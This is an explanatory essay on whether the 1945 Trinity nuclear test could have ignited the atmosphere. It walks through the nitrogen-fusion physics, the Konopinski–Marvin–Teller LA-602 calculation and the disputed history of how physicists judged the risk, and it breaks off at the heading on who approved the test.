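# The Trinity atmospheric-ignition calculation and what it takes to accept a safety argument when everyone is at risk

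## What did the physicists fear, and what did they have to rule out?

Atmospheric ignition is a self-spreading chain of fusion reactions in the air, started by the heat of a nuclear explosion. It has never happened, but for a short time in 1942 some of the people designing an atomic bomb took the possibility seriously, because such a reaction could have spread around the planet and killed everything on it. They worked through the physics and concluded that the air would not ignite. On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, set off the first one in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity.

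The reaction the physicists feared was nuclear, and its fuel would have been the atomic nuclei of the air. The word "ignition" is slightly misleading because it suggests chemical burning, in which a fuel combines with oxygen.

### Teller's question

In the summer of 1942, J. Robert Oppenheimer, a theoretical physicist at the University of California who had just taken charge of bomb design, called a small meeting in Berkeley to review the theory. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the official record of the Los Alamos laboratory, lists nine people present and dates the meeting to late June, while *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (Chadwick, Hale and colleagues, 2023) puts it in July. Serber, one of the nine, recalled in *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that everyone treated the atomic bomb as more or less settled and wanted to "talk about something interesting",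 which turned out to be the hydrogen bomb.

That idea came from Enrico Fermi, the Italian Nobel laureate who built the first nuclear reactor at the end of 1942. According to Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, Fermi suggested to Edward Teller in the autumn of 1941 that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to start the kind of reaction that powers the stars. Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist with a great many ideas, doubted it at first. As HistoryNet tells the story, he and a younger colleague, Emil Konopinski, sat down in Chicago to write a report showing once and for all that it could not be done, and ended up convinced that it could. They took their calculations to Berkeley. (Some accounts make Konopinski a student of Teller's. Chadwick and colleagues name George Uhlenbeck, at Michigan, as his thesis adviser.)

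In a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled how the fear arose. Bethe had worked out in 1938–39 how stars turn hydrogen into helium. The plan for the hydrogen bomb was to use an atomic bomb to ignite a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. One day Teller came in and asked, "Well, how about the air?" Two nitrogen nuclei might collide, form oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. If the bomb heated the air enough for that to happen, the energy might heat the next layer of air, and so on without end. Oppenheimer thought this a terrible possibility and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe put in some numbers and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

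*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) gives a slightly different order of events. In its version, Teller's earliest and roughest equations for a hydrogen bomb already implied that it might ignite the light elements in the Earth's crust, and better numbers had removed the problem by the time of the Berkeley meeting. Bethe and Serber were recalling events from fifty years earlier, so the exact sequence probably can't be recovered. In both versions, though, the fear grew out of the work on the hydrogen bomb and reflected the group's belief in 1942 that deuterium would be easy to ignite. Bethe told Horgan that they later found it very difficult. Had they known this at the time, Teller's question about nitrogen, a much worse fuel, would have sounded much less alarming.

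### Fission, fusion and the barrier between nuclei

An atomic nucleus consists of protons, which carry positive electric charge, and neutrons, which carry none. Like charges repel. To push two particles with Z₁ and Z₂ protons from far apart to within a distance R of each other takes an energy of

E = Z₁Z₂e²/R,

where e is the charge of one proton. Serber uses this formula to explain where the energy of an atomic bomb comes from. A uranium nucleus holds 92 protons in a space about 10,000 times narrower than an atom, so the electrical energy stored in it is something like a hundred million times the energy involved in a chemical reaction. In fission the nucleus splits in two and the halves fly apart, which releases around a third of that store. The result is about 170 million electronvolts, or 170 MeV, per nucleus. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt; a chemical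 bond is worth a few of them.) Each fission also throws out two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei. That is the chain reaction inside the bomb.

The fission chain reaction cannot spread into the air, because the air contains no uranium or plutonium to split. Neutrons from a bomb do turn some of the air's nitrogen into radioactive carbon (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*), but that reaction produces no new neutrons, so it cannot sustain a chain reaction.

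In fusion, two light nuclei meet and regroup into a more tightly bound arrangement, releasing the difference in binding as energy. (The physicists of 1942 said "thermonuclear"; Chadwick and Reed trace the word "fusion", in this sense, to about 1950.) Heat rather than neutrons keeps the reaction going, because the nuclei must move fast to overcome the same electrical repulsion that drives fission. This obstacle, called the Coulomb barrier, is about 0.3 MeV for deuterium and tritium, the two heavy forms of hydrogen, which have one proton each. The barrier rises with the product of the two proton numbers, Z₁Z₂, which is 49 for two nitrogen nuclei, with seven protons each, instead of 1. Nitrogen nuclei are also larger and touch at a greater distance, which partly offsets the increase and gives a barrier of roughly 8.5 MeV.

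Temperature is a measure of the average energy of random motion, so it can also be given in electronvolts. A temperature of 1 million electronvolts is about 11.6 billion degrees. Hawkins and colleagues give the wartime estimate for igniting deuterium as 35 thousand electronvolts, or about 400 million degrees. The nitrogen barrier corresponds to nearly 100 billion degrees.

No bomb comes anywhere near 100 billion degrees, but that doesn't rule out nitrogen fusion, because nuclei can fuse at temperatures well below the barrier. The deuterium figure of 35 thousand electronvolts, for example, is only about a tenth of the barrier between heavy-hydrogen nuclei. Fusion can happen at these lower temperatures because a few nuclei in any hot gas move much faster than the average, and because a nucleus without enough energy to climb the barrier occasionally passes through it, a quantum effect known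 as tunnelling. The barrier therefore makes nitrogen fusion rare but not impossible, so what matters is how rare it is.

The likelihood that two nuclei will react depends on their cross section, the effective target area that one presents to the other. Physicists measure it in barns (one barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). For fusion it changes steeply with energy, and in the 1940s theory could not reliably predict it for a particular pair of nuclei. When a team at Purdue University first measured the deuterium–tritium cross section in 1943, the result was so large that Bethe "simply did not believe our results", according to a team member's account in Chadwick and colleagues. Later measurements at Los Alamos put it at a hundred times the figure for two deuterium nuclei. If such simple nuclei could produce so large a surprise, nitrogen might too, and nobody measured the cross section for nitrogen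 on nitrogen until the 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator for the purpose. The physicists therefore assumed the largest value that theory allowed.

### Why nitrogen

Nitrogen makes up about 78 per cent of the air and, as Wiescher and Langanke explain, is easier to break up than oxygen, the other main constituent. A collision between two nitrogen nuclei releases the most energy, up to 17.7 MeV, when it produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Uranium fission releases 170 MeV, but nitrogen is so much lighter that it would yield almost nine-tenths as much energy weight for weight. A cubic metre of air at ground level holds a little under a kilogram of nitrogen. If all of it reacted, it would release the equivalent of some 13,000 tons of TNT, not far short of the Trinity explosion. The air held plenty of fuel, so the Earth's safety had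 to depend on that fuel being difficult to burn.

The other reaction the physicists feared was between hydrogen and nitrogen. A hydrogen nucleus has only one proton, so the barrier between it and a nitrogen nucleus is much lower than the barrier between two nitrogen nuclei. Air always contains some hydrogen in water vapour, but the small amount limits how much it can contribute.

In Compton's later account, which Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus, the original worry included the hydrogen in the oceans. Teller called the ocean version "quite wrong" in an interview for Web of Stories and said that the concern had been the air. He explained that the only hydrogen in seawater that fuses at all readily is deuterium, and that its nuclei are "so few and far between" that the energy would be gone before a reaction could get under way. Only about one hydrogen atom in six thousand is deuterium. Ordinary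 hydrogen fuses with itself so slowly that the Sun has been using up its supply for more than four billion years. Teller seems to be right about the physics, but this does not settle what Oppenheimer told Compton in 1942.

### Starting a reaction and spreading it

Some nitrogen nuclei near the bomb can easily fuse without the fusion spreading outward indefinitely, and only unlimited spread would have ended the world. Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction when they discuss whether the bomb might have "set the atmosphere on fire".

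Physicists had already seen this in the laboratory. In 1934, physicists in Cambridge fused deuterium by firing a beam of nuclei at a target, and the target did not explode. A 1938 experiment by Arthur Ruhlig at the University of Michigan is even more relevant. He fired deuterium nuclei into a target rich in deuterium. Some fused and made fast-moving tritium, and a few of the tritium nuclei then fused too, giving off energetic neutrons that Ruhlig believed he had detected. The chain stopped after these two reactions because, on the modern calculations that Chadwick and colleagues report, only about four in every 100,000 tritium nuclei would have fused before losing their energy to the surrounding material.

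Heating the whole material makes fusion easier to sustain. In a hot gas the neighbouring nuclei are also moving fast, so energy that one nucleus loses in a collision can still help another pair fuse, as long as the energy stays in the gas. Some always escapes, mainly as radiation. Hawkins and colleagues define the ignition point as the temperature at which the energy from fusion just equals the energy lost. Below that temperature the reaction dies away, while above it the gas keeps heating itself and can ignite the gas next to it.

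The physicists could therefore show that the air was safe in either of two ways. They could show that air has no ignition point, because at every temperature it loses energy faster than fusion supplies it. Or they could allow that air might have an ignition point and show that no bomb would heat enough of it that far. A tiny pocket of very hot air would not be enough, because energy leaks out of a small volume before it can cause further reactions. Bethe used both arguments in a later explanation that HistoryNet quotes. He said that the bomb would heat only a small volume, and that even if reactions began there, radiation would carry the energy off faster than they produced it. An argument that depends on the size of the bomb has to be redone each time somebody designs a bigger one, whereas showing that air cannot sustain fusion at any temperature would cover every bomb.

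### An argument in place of a test

The physicists needed a safety argument, which is a reasoned case, with evidence, that a proposed action will not cause a stated harm. Engineers often make such arguments, and they usually back them with a trial, such as loading a bridge before opening it or running an engine on a stand. Trinity was itself a trial, because the plutonium bomb had a complicated design and its builders wanted to know whether it would work before they relied on it in war.

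The physicists could not run a trial to find out whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Only an atomic explosion could make open air that hot, and because everyone shares one atmosphere, a test that went wrong would itself have been the catastrophe. Experimenters could in principle have checked parts of the argument beforehand, above all the nitrogen cross section, but they did not have that measurement in 1945. The physicists had to rely on theory and on the judgement of the people who knew it best.

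The physicists disagreed about how much work the question deserved. Serber never considered it a serious threat, calling it "a question only for a few hours". Bethe also found the answer quickly and had no doubt about it when he looked back in 1991. But in another recollection, quoted by HistoryNet, he said the possibility was so drastic that the group felt it should not "rely on our physical intuition" or on formulae written down in a single day. So Konopinski and Teller redid the calculation at greater length, and the project went on building the bomb.

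How good was the physicists' final argument? Who examined and accepted it on behalf of the many people who didn't know anyone was asking whether the test was safe? What would the argument have had to look like for them to call off the test?

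## How does the calculation show that air will not burn?

The fullest public account of the calculation is LA-602, a Los Alamos report titled *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Konopinski and Teller wrote it with Cloyd Marvin, a technician at the laboratory, in the year after the Trinity test, and it stayed secret until 1979. Most of it compares how fast very hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as radiation. The three concluded that the loss is faster at every temperature, so air has no ignition point. They also asked whether any bomb could heat enough air to the temperatures where the two rates are closest, and found that the bombs then under consideration fell far short.

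Several of the inputs were poorly known in 1946, so the calculation uses conservative assumptions wherever there was doubt. Nearly every number below therefore makes the danger look greater than it probably is.

### Energy gained from fusion

When two nitrogen nuclei react, their 14 protons and 14 neutrons can form magnesium and an alpha particle, aluminium and a proton, silicon and a neutron, or oxygen and carbon. The magnesium reaction releases 17.7 MeV, while the oxygen–carbon reaction releases about 10.5 MeV. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller assumed that every reaction releases 17.7 MeV. A complete merger into silicon would release more, about 27 MeV, but nuclei rarely merge without emitting a particle. When they do merge completely, the energy comes out as gamma rays, which would escape instead of heating the air.

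They also needed the cross section and, having no measurement, estimated it from the size of the nuclei. If two nuclei react every time they touch, the cross section is the area of a circle whose radius is the distance between their centres at contact, which comes to about 2 barns. Real nuclei often touch without reacting, so this estimate should be too high, and later measurements showed that it was.

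The rate of energy gain for each nitrogen nucleus is

G = ½N⟨σv⟩Q.

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section is σ, the relative speed of two nuclei is v, and Q is the 17.7 MeV that each reaction releases. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds in a gas at a given temperature. A nucleus sweeps out a volume σv every second and reacts with whatever lies inside it. The factor of one half appears because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

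At a temperature of 10 MeV, two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres a second on average. With a cross section of 2 barns, a given nucleus would react after about 7 microseconds, and the gain comes to 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus. If the cross section stays fixed, only the speed depends on temperature, and the formula shortens to

G = 0.42√Tₙ MeV per microsecond,

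where Tₙ is the temperature of the nuclei in MeV.

A fixed cross section greatly overestimates the reaction rate at low temperatures because it ignores the repulsion between nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore ran a second version of the calculation. They kept the cross section at 2 barns for collisions above the Coulomb barrier of about 8.5 MeV. Below that energy, they reduced it according to the probability of tunnelling, using a formula that the physicist George Gamow derived in 1928. Wiescher and Langanke explain that Gamow and Teller had used the same method in 1938 to calculate how fast nuclei react in stars.

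Tunnelling makes an enormous difference. In Gamow's theory the reaction rate between nitrogen nuclei at low temperature varies mainly as

exp(−48/T^(1/3)),

with T again in MeV. At 5 million degrees the exponent is about −640, which leaves the rate more than two hundred powers of ten below the one for a fixed cross section. At 10 MeV, by contrast, most collisions clear the barrier and the two versions nearly agree.

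In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Bethe (1946) considered how far Gamow's formula could be trusted where nobody had made measurements. He wrote that physicists should be wary of extrapolating from their laboratory measurements to higher energies, where new phenomena would certainly appear, but that nuclei in heated air have lower energies. Experiments on light nuclei had always confirmed the formula when it was extrapolated to lower energies. The main danger he saw was a resonance, a particular energy at which two nuclei react unusually readily. He allowed for the strongest resonance possible and still found the result many powers of ten short of a chain reaction.

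### Hydrogen and the products of the reaction

Hydrogen needed separate treatment because its barrier is lower. Ordinary air contains little of it, but Konopinski, Marvin and Teller worried that a bomb's heat might add more by raising clouds of steam over the ocean.

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put an upper limit on what the protons could contribute. The geometric cross section for a proton and a nitrogen nucleus is about 1 barn, half the figure they had already assumed for two nitrogen nuclei. The proton reactions also release less energy. When a proton joins ordinary nitrogen, it forms oxygen and releases about 7 MeV, mostly as a gamma ray that does not help keep the air hot. Nitrogen-15, the rarer form, reacts with a proton to give carbon and an alpha particle, which would heat the air, but only about one nitrogen atom in 270 is nitrogen-15. They concluded that protons could not add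 enough to overturn the result for nitrogen.

This argument concerns very high temperatures, at which the low barrier no longer gives protons much advantage. For lower temperatures, the Sun is a useful comparison. Bethe pointed out that protons in the Sun's core, which he took to be at 20 million degrees, react with carbon nuclei so slowly that the carbon would last several million years even if nothing replaced it. He thought the reaction with nitrogen was about as likely. Hydrogen in steam around a bomb would be cooler than hydrogen in the Sun's core and would react even more slowly.

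The reaction products could also release energy. When two nitrogen nuclei react, they can emit a proton, a neutron or an alpha particle, which might hit another nitrogen nucleus before it slows down. For protons, the limit above applies again. For neutrons and alpha particles, the available measurements showed scattered resonances with peaks of about an eighth of a barn. That is a sixteenth of the cross section assumed for the original reaction, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left the secondary reactions out of the energy balance.

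### Energy lost as radiation

At these temperatures every atom in the air has lost its electrons, leaving a gas of bare nuclei and free electrons. Fusion products share their energy with other nuclei faster than with electrons, so the nuclei settle at one temperature, Tₙ, and the electrons at a lower one, Tₑ. Whenever an electron passes a nucleus, the electrical pull between them bends the electron's path, and the electron gives off a photon, a particle of light. This radiation, called bremsstrahlung ("braking radiation"), is the main way very hot air loses energy.

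Apart from some smaller corrections, the rate of loss for each nitrogen nucleus has the form

L = C⟨vₑ(1 + Eₑ/mc²)⟩.

In this expression vₑ is the speed of an electron, Eₑ its kinetic energy, and mc² the energy equivalent of its mass, 0.511 MeV. The constant C combines the density of the air, the electric charges and the strength of the electromagnetic force. When the electrons are fairly cool, the formula reduces to

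L = 1.7√Tₑ MeV per microsecond.

The number 1.7 is four times the 0.42 in the formula for the gain. So if electrons and nuclei always had the same temperature, the air would lose energy at least four times as fast as fusion could supply it, even if the nuclei did not repel each other. The margin would also grow with temperature, because the term Eₑ/mc² becomes important for fast electrons.

But the electrons are cooler than the nuclei. They receive energy from the nuclei and lose it as radiation, and their temperature settles where the gain equals the loss. As the electrons get faster, they spend less time near each nucleus and pick up less energy from it. With the nuclei at 10 MeV, the electrons reach less than 0.5 MeV. They therefore radiate much less than they would at the temperature of the nuclei, which makes the result uncomfortably close.

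The argument also depends on the radiation escaping. Air is very transparent to photons of these energies, so Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated the radiation as lost. A large enough region of hot air would trap it, but they argued that even trapped radiation would not keep the air hot, because space has an enormous capacity to hold radiation. The energy needed to fill a given volume rises with the fourth power of the temperature, so raising the temperature tenfold takes ten thousand times the energy.

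Trapping the radiation would not keep the reaction going. If all the nitrogen in a cubic metre of air fused and none of the energy escaped, the energy would fill that cubic metre with radiation at about 17 million degrees, close to the temperature at the centre of the Sun. That is far too cool for nitrogen to fuse at any appreciable rate. The same calculation also answers an objection that the Trinity photographs might suggest, since Wiescher and Langanke note that the young fireball was opaque and held its heat in.

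The estimate of energy loss probably had firmer support than the estimate of energy gain. Bremsstrahlung involves only the electromagnetic force, which theorists understood much better than the forces inside the nucleus. Wiescher, in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, also argues that secret wartime experiments at the University of Notre Dame's particle accelerator provided a basis for the estimates of energy loss and confirmed them. The original results were classified, so he relies partly on what the experimenters published later. LA-602 had no comparable measurement of the nitrogen cross section.

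### How close the two rates come

LA-602 compares the two rates by dividing one by the other:

safety factor = L/G.

Above 1 the reaction dies out, and at 1 the air would have reached its ignition point.

With tunnelling taken into account, the safety factor is enormous at low temperatures because almost no nuclei react. It falls rapidly as the nuclei heat up, because more collisions get past the barrier while the radiation increases only slowly, since the electrons heat up more slowly than the nuclei. The abstract, which Wiescher quotes, calls this fall "disquieting" and puts the safety factor at only about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV. At that temperature, fusion would supply about 1.3 MeV per microsecond for each nucleus, and radiation would remove about 2 MeV.

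Konopinski, Marvin and Teller maintained that losses exceed gains at any temperature, and the formulas suggest why. Once nearly all collisions clear the barrier, the gain grows only as the square root of the temperature. By then the electrons are moving close to the speed of light, and their radiation grows at roughly the same rate, so the safety factor levels off.

An earlier version of the calculation, made at the start of the Los Alamos project, had found a larger safety margin. At 3 MeV, the reaction failed to sustain itself by a factor of 60, also using the largest cross section that theory allowed. Electron temperature may explain most of the difference. Electrons as hot as the nuclei, at 3 MeV, would radiate about fifty times as much energy as fusion supplied, even with the fixed cross section of 2 barns. The cooler electrons in LA-602 radiate only a small part of that. If this explanation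 is right, a more careful treatment of the physics removed most of the apparent margin.

The safety factor falls from several thousand at lower temperatures to 1.6 in air at more than 100 billion degrees. Because the 1.6 applies at that temperature and already includes the exaggerated cross section and energy release, it doesn't mean that the air came within 60 per cent of igniting at Trinity. For the factor to fall to 1 at that temperature, the average nitrogen cross section would have to exceed 3 barns, well above the area that the nuclei present to each other.

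Still, a factor of 1.6 leaves little room for an error elsewhere in the calculation, such as in the electron temperature. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wanted a better measurement of the cross section, even though they thought temperatures approaching 10 MeV were hardly possible.

### Heating enough air

A bomb would have to heat a large volume of air to reach those temperatures, because the fusion products carry most of the energy and can't keep the hot region hot if they fly out of it before slowing down.

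The most energetic product is the alpha particle, which leaves the magnesium reaction with about 15 MeV. In ordinary air it would stop within about 20 centimetres, losing its energy to slow-moving electrons. In air already billions of degrees hot, the electrons move so fast that they absorb its energy much less efficiently, so it travels much farther. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller put the distance at 57 metres, so they took a sphere of that radius as the smallest volume that could retain a substantial part of the energy.

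They could then estimate how large a bomb it would take:

1. A sphere 57 metres in radius has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei.
2. At a temperature of 10 MeV each nucleus has an average energy of 15 MeV, which makes about 4.6 × 10³² MeV for all of them. The electrons, seven for each nucleus, add roughly half as much again. The total is about 7 × 10³² MeV.
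3. One kilogram of uranium or plutonium releases a little over 4 × 10²⁶ MeV if every nucleus splits. Heating the sphere would therefore take about 1.5 million kilograms, all of it fissioned and all of the energy going into the air.
4. At most about 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy is available for this purpose, because the heavy nuclei inside the bomb make electrons radiate very efficiently and most of the energy comes out as radiation. That raises the requirement to about 150 million kilograms.

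Trinity released as much energy as about 20,000 tons of TNT, which corresponds to the fission of little more than 1 kilogram of plutonium. It fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

Bethe reached the same conclusion by looking at the bomb. Its firing mechanism, neutron reflector and other inert parts weigh many times more than the material that undergoes fission, and they absorb much of the heat. He estimated that the surrounding air or water would reach about 1 million degrees, while Wiescher and Langanke estimated a few million. Either way, the air stays tens of thousands of times cooler than the 10 MeV at which the safety factor becomes small.

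LA-602 also considers the case in which every reaction produces oxygen and carbon. These nuclei carry more charge than an alpha particle and stop sooner, so a sphere of only 7 metres would be enough for ignition. Its volume is about 540 times smaller than the previous one. The table shows how this changes the amount of fuel needed, and applies the same arithmetic to a hydrogen bomb burning deuterium, which yields about five times as much energy per kilogram as uranium.

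| Bomb and reaction in the air | Radius of sphere | Fuel needed if all the energy heats the air |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb, magnesium and alpha particle | 57 m | 1.5 million kg |
| Fission bomb, oxygen and carbon | 7 m | 3,000 kg |
| Deuterium bomb, magnesium and alpha particle | 57 m | 340,000 kg |
| Deuterium bomb, oxygen and carbon | 7 m | 600 kg |

For a fission bomb, the 1 per cent limit makes these amounts a hundred times larger, so even the 7-metre sphere would need about 300,000 kilograms. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller thought a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous. Because deuterium nuclei have only one proton each and cause little radiation, much more of the energy could reach the air as fast-moving particles. As a liquid, 340,000 kilograms of deuterium would fill about 2,000 cubic metres, consistent with the abstract's statement that a dangerous bomb would have to be larger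 than 1,000 cubic metres.

Six hundred kilograms of deuterium would fit in a small room. A real bomb could not put all its energy into a 7-metre sphere of air, since it would also have to heat its casing and fission trigger. But in the oxygen–carbon case, the size of the explosion is much less reassuring for a large hydrogen bomb than it was for Trinity. The energy balance is more favourable in this case, because the reaction releases about 10.5 MeV instead of 17.7, which raises the lowest safety factor from 1.6 to about 2.7.

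Several other effects would have reduced the share of a bomb's energy that could drive a reaction in the air. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller left them out, in keeping with their policy of making the most dangerous assumption wherever they were uncertain.

### Radiation from a larger fireball

If somebody did build a bomb large enough to heat the 57-metre sphere, another energy loss would become important. This loss occurs through Compton scattering, named after Arthur Compton, whom Oppenheimer had consulted in 1942.

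Compton discovered that a photon can bounce off an electron and give up some of its energy. When the electron is very hot, the photon usually gains energy instead, a process physicists call inverse Compton scattering. The photon carries that energy away, leaving less in the gas to drive fusion.

This matters little in a small volume of hot air, because most photons escape without hitting anything. A photon of the relevant energy travels roughly 50 to 100 metres through air before it meets an electron, so a good share of the photons will scatter before leaving a sphere tens of metres across. The hot region has to be large to retain the alpha particles' energy, but a larger region also loses more energy through scattering. According to the abstract, this is a further safety factor that would make a chain reaction impossible even with a bomb of the required size.

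Konopinski, Marvin and Teller then considered what would happen if the reaction started and spread. Once the burning region was large, any small part of its edge would be nearly flat, so they modelled it as a flat wave with hot gas behind it. As the wave advances, the layer of hot gas thickens and photons have to pass more electrons before they escape. The losses from scattering therefore keep growing, while the energy supplied by each kilogram of air stays the same. They concluded that the wave would go out after a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere. They wrote that their numbers might be somewhat wrong, but that a simple flat wave would have to die out eventually.

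### Two defences and what they share

LA-602 thus uses both the energy balance and the difficulty of heating enough air to argue that the air will not burn. How much does each argument depend on the other?

The two arguments are largely independent, so one can hold if the other fails. If nitrogen were somewhat more reactive than expected at high energies, with a cross section twice the assumed one, the safety factor at 10 MeV would fall below 1 and air would have an ignition point in that region. Trinity would still have been safe by a factor of about 100 million in bomb size. If bombs became enormously more powerful, the energy balance would still hold, with help from inverse Compton scattering.

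A serious mistake about tunnelling at low energies would undermine both the energy balance and the argument that igniting the air would take an impossibly large bomb. Suppose that nitrogen fused readily at 0.1 MeV, or about 1 billion degrees. The energy balance would fail there, and heating a sphere of the same size would take only about a twentieth as much energy as heating it to 10 MeV. At even lower temperatures, the alpha particles would stop sooner, so a smaller sphere would be enough. The size of the bomb needed would therefore fall quickly with the ignition temperature.

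Both arguments therefore depend on the Coulomb barrier and on Gamow's account of how rarely nuclei pass through it. This was a sound basis, because the electrical repulsion between nuclei was among the best understood parts of physics in the 1940s. At the few million degrees that a bomb produces in air, tunnelling theory predicts that nitrogen reacts hundreds of orders of magnitude less readily than LA-602's fixed cross section assumes. The narrow margin of 1.6 is much less important for Trinity than its prominence in the abstract suggests, because it applies to air tens of thousands of times hotter than a bomb could make it.

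Only the energy balance applies to bombs not yet designed. Bethe believed that even future bombs would probably be safe, but wrote that a detailed study of each improved design would be "absolutely essential" before a test.

### What the calculation left open

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less confident at the end of their report than at the start. They had shown that a simple flat wave of burning would go out, but they could not entirely rule out a "less simple mode of burning" that would keep itself going. They gave no example of how such burning might work, so there was no specific process to calculate.

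They also pointed out that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might be catastrophic worldwide, because of the shock to the ground and the radioactive contamination. Fusing all the nitrogen within 200 metres of a bomb would release more than 400,000 megatons, about 20 million times the energy of Trinity. A safe test therefore requires more than the mathematical condition that the reaction eventually dies out. The argument that air never reaches an ignition point also covers this limited reaction, but the argument about a spreading wave does not.

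LA-602's abstract calls a chain reaction in air impossible once Compton scattering comes into play, but its final paragraph is more guarded. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote there that it was "unreasonable to expect" that the nitrogen reaction could propagate, and that unlimited spread was even less likely. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental foundation. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* is less cautious and says physicists already knew before Trinity that atmospheric ignition was impossible.

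## How was the decision to go ahead made?

Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did not write LA-602 until 1946, so nobody at Trinity had read it. The people who set off the bomb relied on earlier work, mainly a quick calculation that Bethe made in the summer of 1942 and a longer one that Konopinski and Teller made at Los Alamos, probably in 1943. No formal review of either calculation has been found, nor any signed approval or written limit on the risk. As far as one can tell, the physicists who understood the problem became convinced that the bomb would not ignite the atmosphere, and the project carried on without anyone making a separate decision about the risk.

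### Oppenheimer's journey to Michigan

Oppenheimer took over bomb design in June 1942, and at the Berkeley meeting that summer Teller asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Serber recalled that Teller would arrive every morning with a new idea and that Bethe would prove overnight that it was "cockeyed". In a 1982 interview quoted in Nautilus, Bethe said he had not believed in atmospheric ignition "from the first minute" and had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation.

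Oppenheimer set off to see Compton before Bethe had persuaded him. Compton was his superior, and Wiescher and Langanke add that he was also the leading expert on how photons scatter and how very hot gases cool, which made him a good person to ask. He was on holiday with his wife and son at a lakeside house in Michigan. Oppenheimer telephoned to say he was coming and made the long journey by train, and Compton drove him to the lake, where they could talk in private. (Wiescher and Langanke have Compton meeting the train in Chicago, but Otsego Lake is more than 250 miles from there, so a station in Michigan seems more likely.)

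Sources also disagree about the year of the meeting. Wiescher and Langanke put it in the summer of 1942, while Nautilus and Becker Medical Library's *Oppenheimer* put it in July 1943. The earlier date fits the other evidence much better. Bethe told Horgan that Oppenheimer went to Compton in direct response to Teller's question and accepted the reassuring answer when he got back. In Compton's account, Oppenheimer also brought the news that an atomic bomb might set off fusion in hydrogen, but that idea was at least a year old by July 1943. By then Oppenheimer was running Los Alamos and no longer worked under Compton.

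Compton described the meeting in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956). According to Wiescher and Langanke, he recalled that he and Oppenheimer concluded they needed more experiments to confirm that the air would not ignite. Nautilus reports that the two men felt they had to press ahead because Germany might also be building a bomb, and that they would try to estimate the risk in the meantime.

These versions are compatible, because only exploding a bomb could ignite the air. In the summer of 1942 the project did not have enough uranium or plutonium for a bomb, so it could continue for years before anyone had to rely on the calculation. But nobody measured the nitrogen cross section before Trinity, although that was probably the most useful experiment to do. There is also no sign that Compton and Oppenheimer met again after the bomb was ready to discuss whether they now knew enough.

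Serber thought Oppenheimer had made a "big mistake" by mentioning the idea to Compton on the telephone, and he complained that Compton lacked the sense to "shut up about it". The idea then got into a document that went to Washington. Every so often somebody noticed it and sent the question back to the physicists, so it "never was laid to rest". Serber does not identify the document or the people who kept asking. His irritation is understandable, since he thought Bethe had settled the matter in a few hours, but it was also reasonable for an official who had not seen Bethe's numbers to ask again.

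### What the physicists had on paper

Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943. In April Serber gave five lectures there on everything the project knew about making an atomic bomb, and the laboratory handed the notes to new arrivals. None of the notes' 22 sections has a title about the atmosphere. Yet Hawkins and colleagues, writing in 1946 and 1947, say that the project gave the question of atmospheric ignition "the most careful attention" early on. Bethe told Horgan that Teller had put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos and that Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers on it".

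Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, may have found a reference to one of these papers. He writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Konopinski and Teller apparently produced an unpublished report on ignition in 1943. He has seen only the reference, which gives the report's number as LA-001. He finds that number suspiciously similar to LA-1, the number of Serber's lecture notes, so the reference may contain a mistake.

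The safety margin of 60 at 3 MeV, given in the official history by Hawkins and colleagues, is probably the best guide to the wartime calculation. They add that 3 MeV was 100 times the temperature at which the physicists expected the deuterium in a hydrogen bomb to start reacting, and even further above the temperature of a fission bomb. If the physicists at Trinity relied on that result, they had a larger safety margin in mind than the 1.6 that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller later reported in secret.

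Serber recalled that Bethe had already used two of the arguments in LA-602, the energy needed to fill space with radiation and the inverse Compton effect, against Teller's hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1942. Wellerstein isn't sure that LA-602 follows the exact reasoning of 1945, but he thinks the 1945 argument was probably similar, and Serber's recollection supports him.

There is little evidence that anyone rechecked the calculation between 1943 and the test. Serber's story implies that the physicists had to answer the question several times, but he gives no dates and does not say whether anyone did new calculations or just repeated the old answer. *The Berkeley summer study*, a Los Alamos anniversary article, says that the worry did not entirely go away until Trinity, despite Bethe's result.

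On 31 October 1945, Teller wrote to Fermi that there was not "the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere, but that the risk had been greater at the first test in July, because the physicists' conclusions had then rested on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Wellerstein, who quotes the letter, suspects Teller of exaggerating the earlier uncertainty to make the hydrogen bomb look safe by comparison. That is quite possible, since Teller badly wanted to build one, but he had also worked on the calculation and was writing only three and a half months after the test.

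Nobody could have based their approval of the Trinity test on LA-602, because the report appeared at least nine months after the test. Wellerstein dates it to 14 August 1946, while other sources give April of that year. The common claim that it appeared six months before the test is therefore wrong by at least fifteen months.

### Who approved the test?

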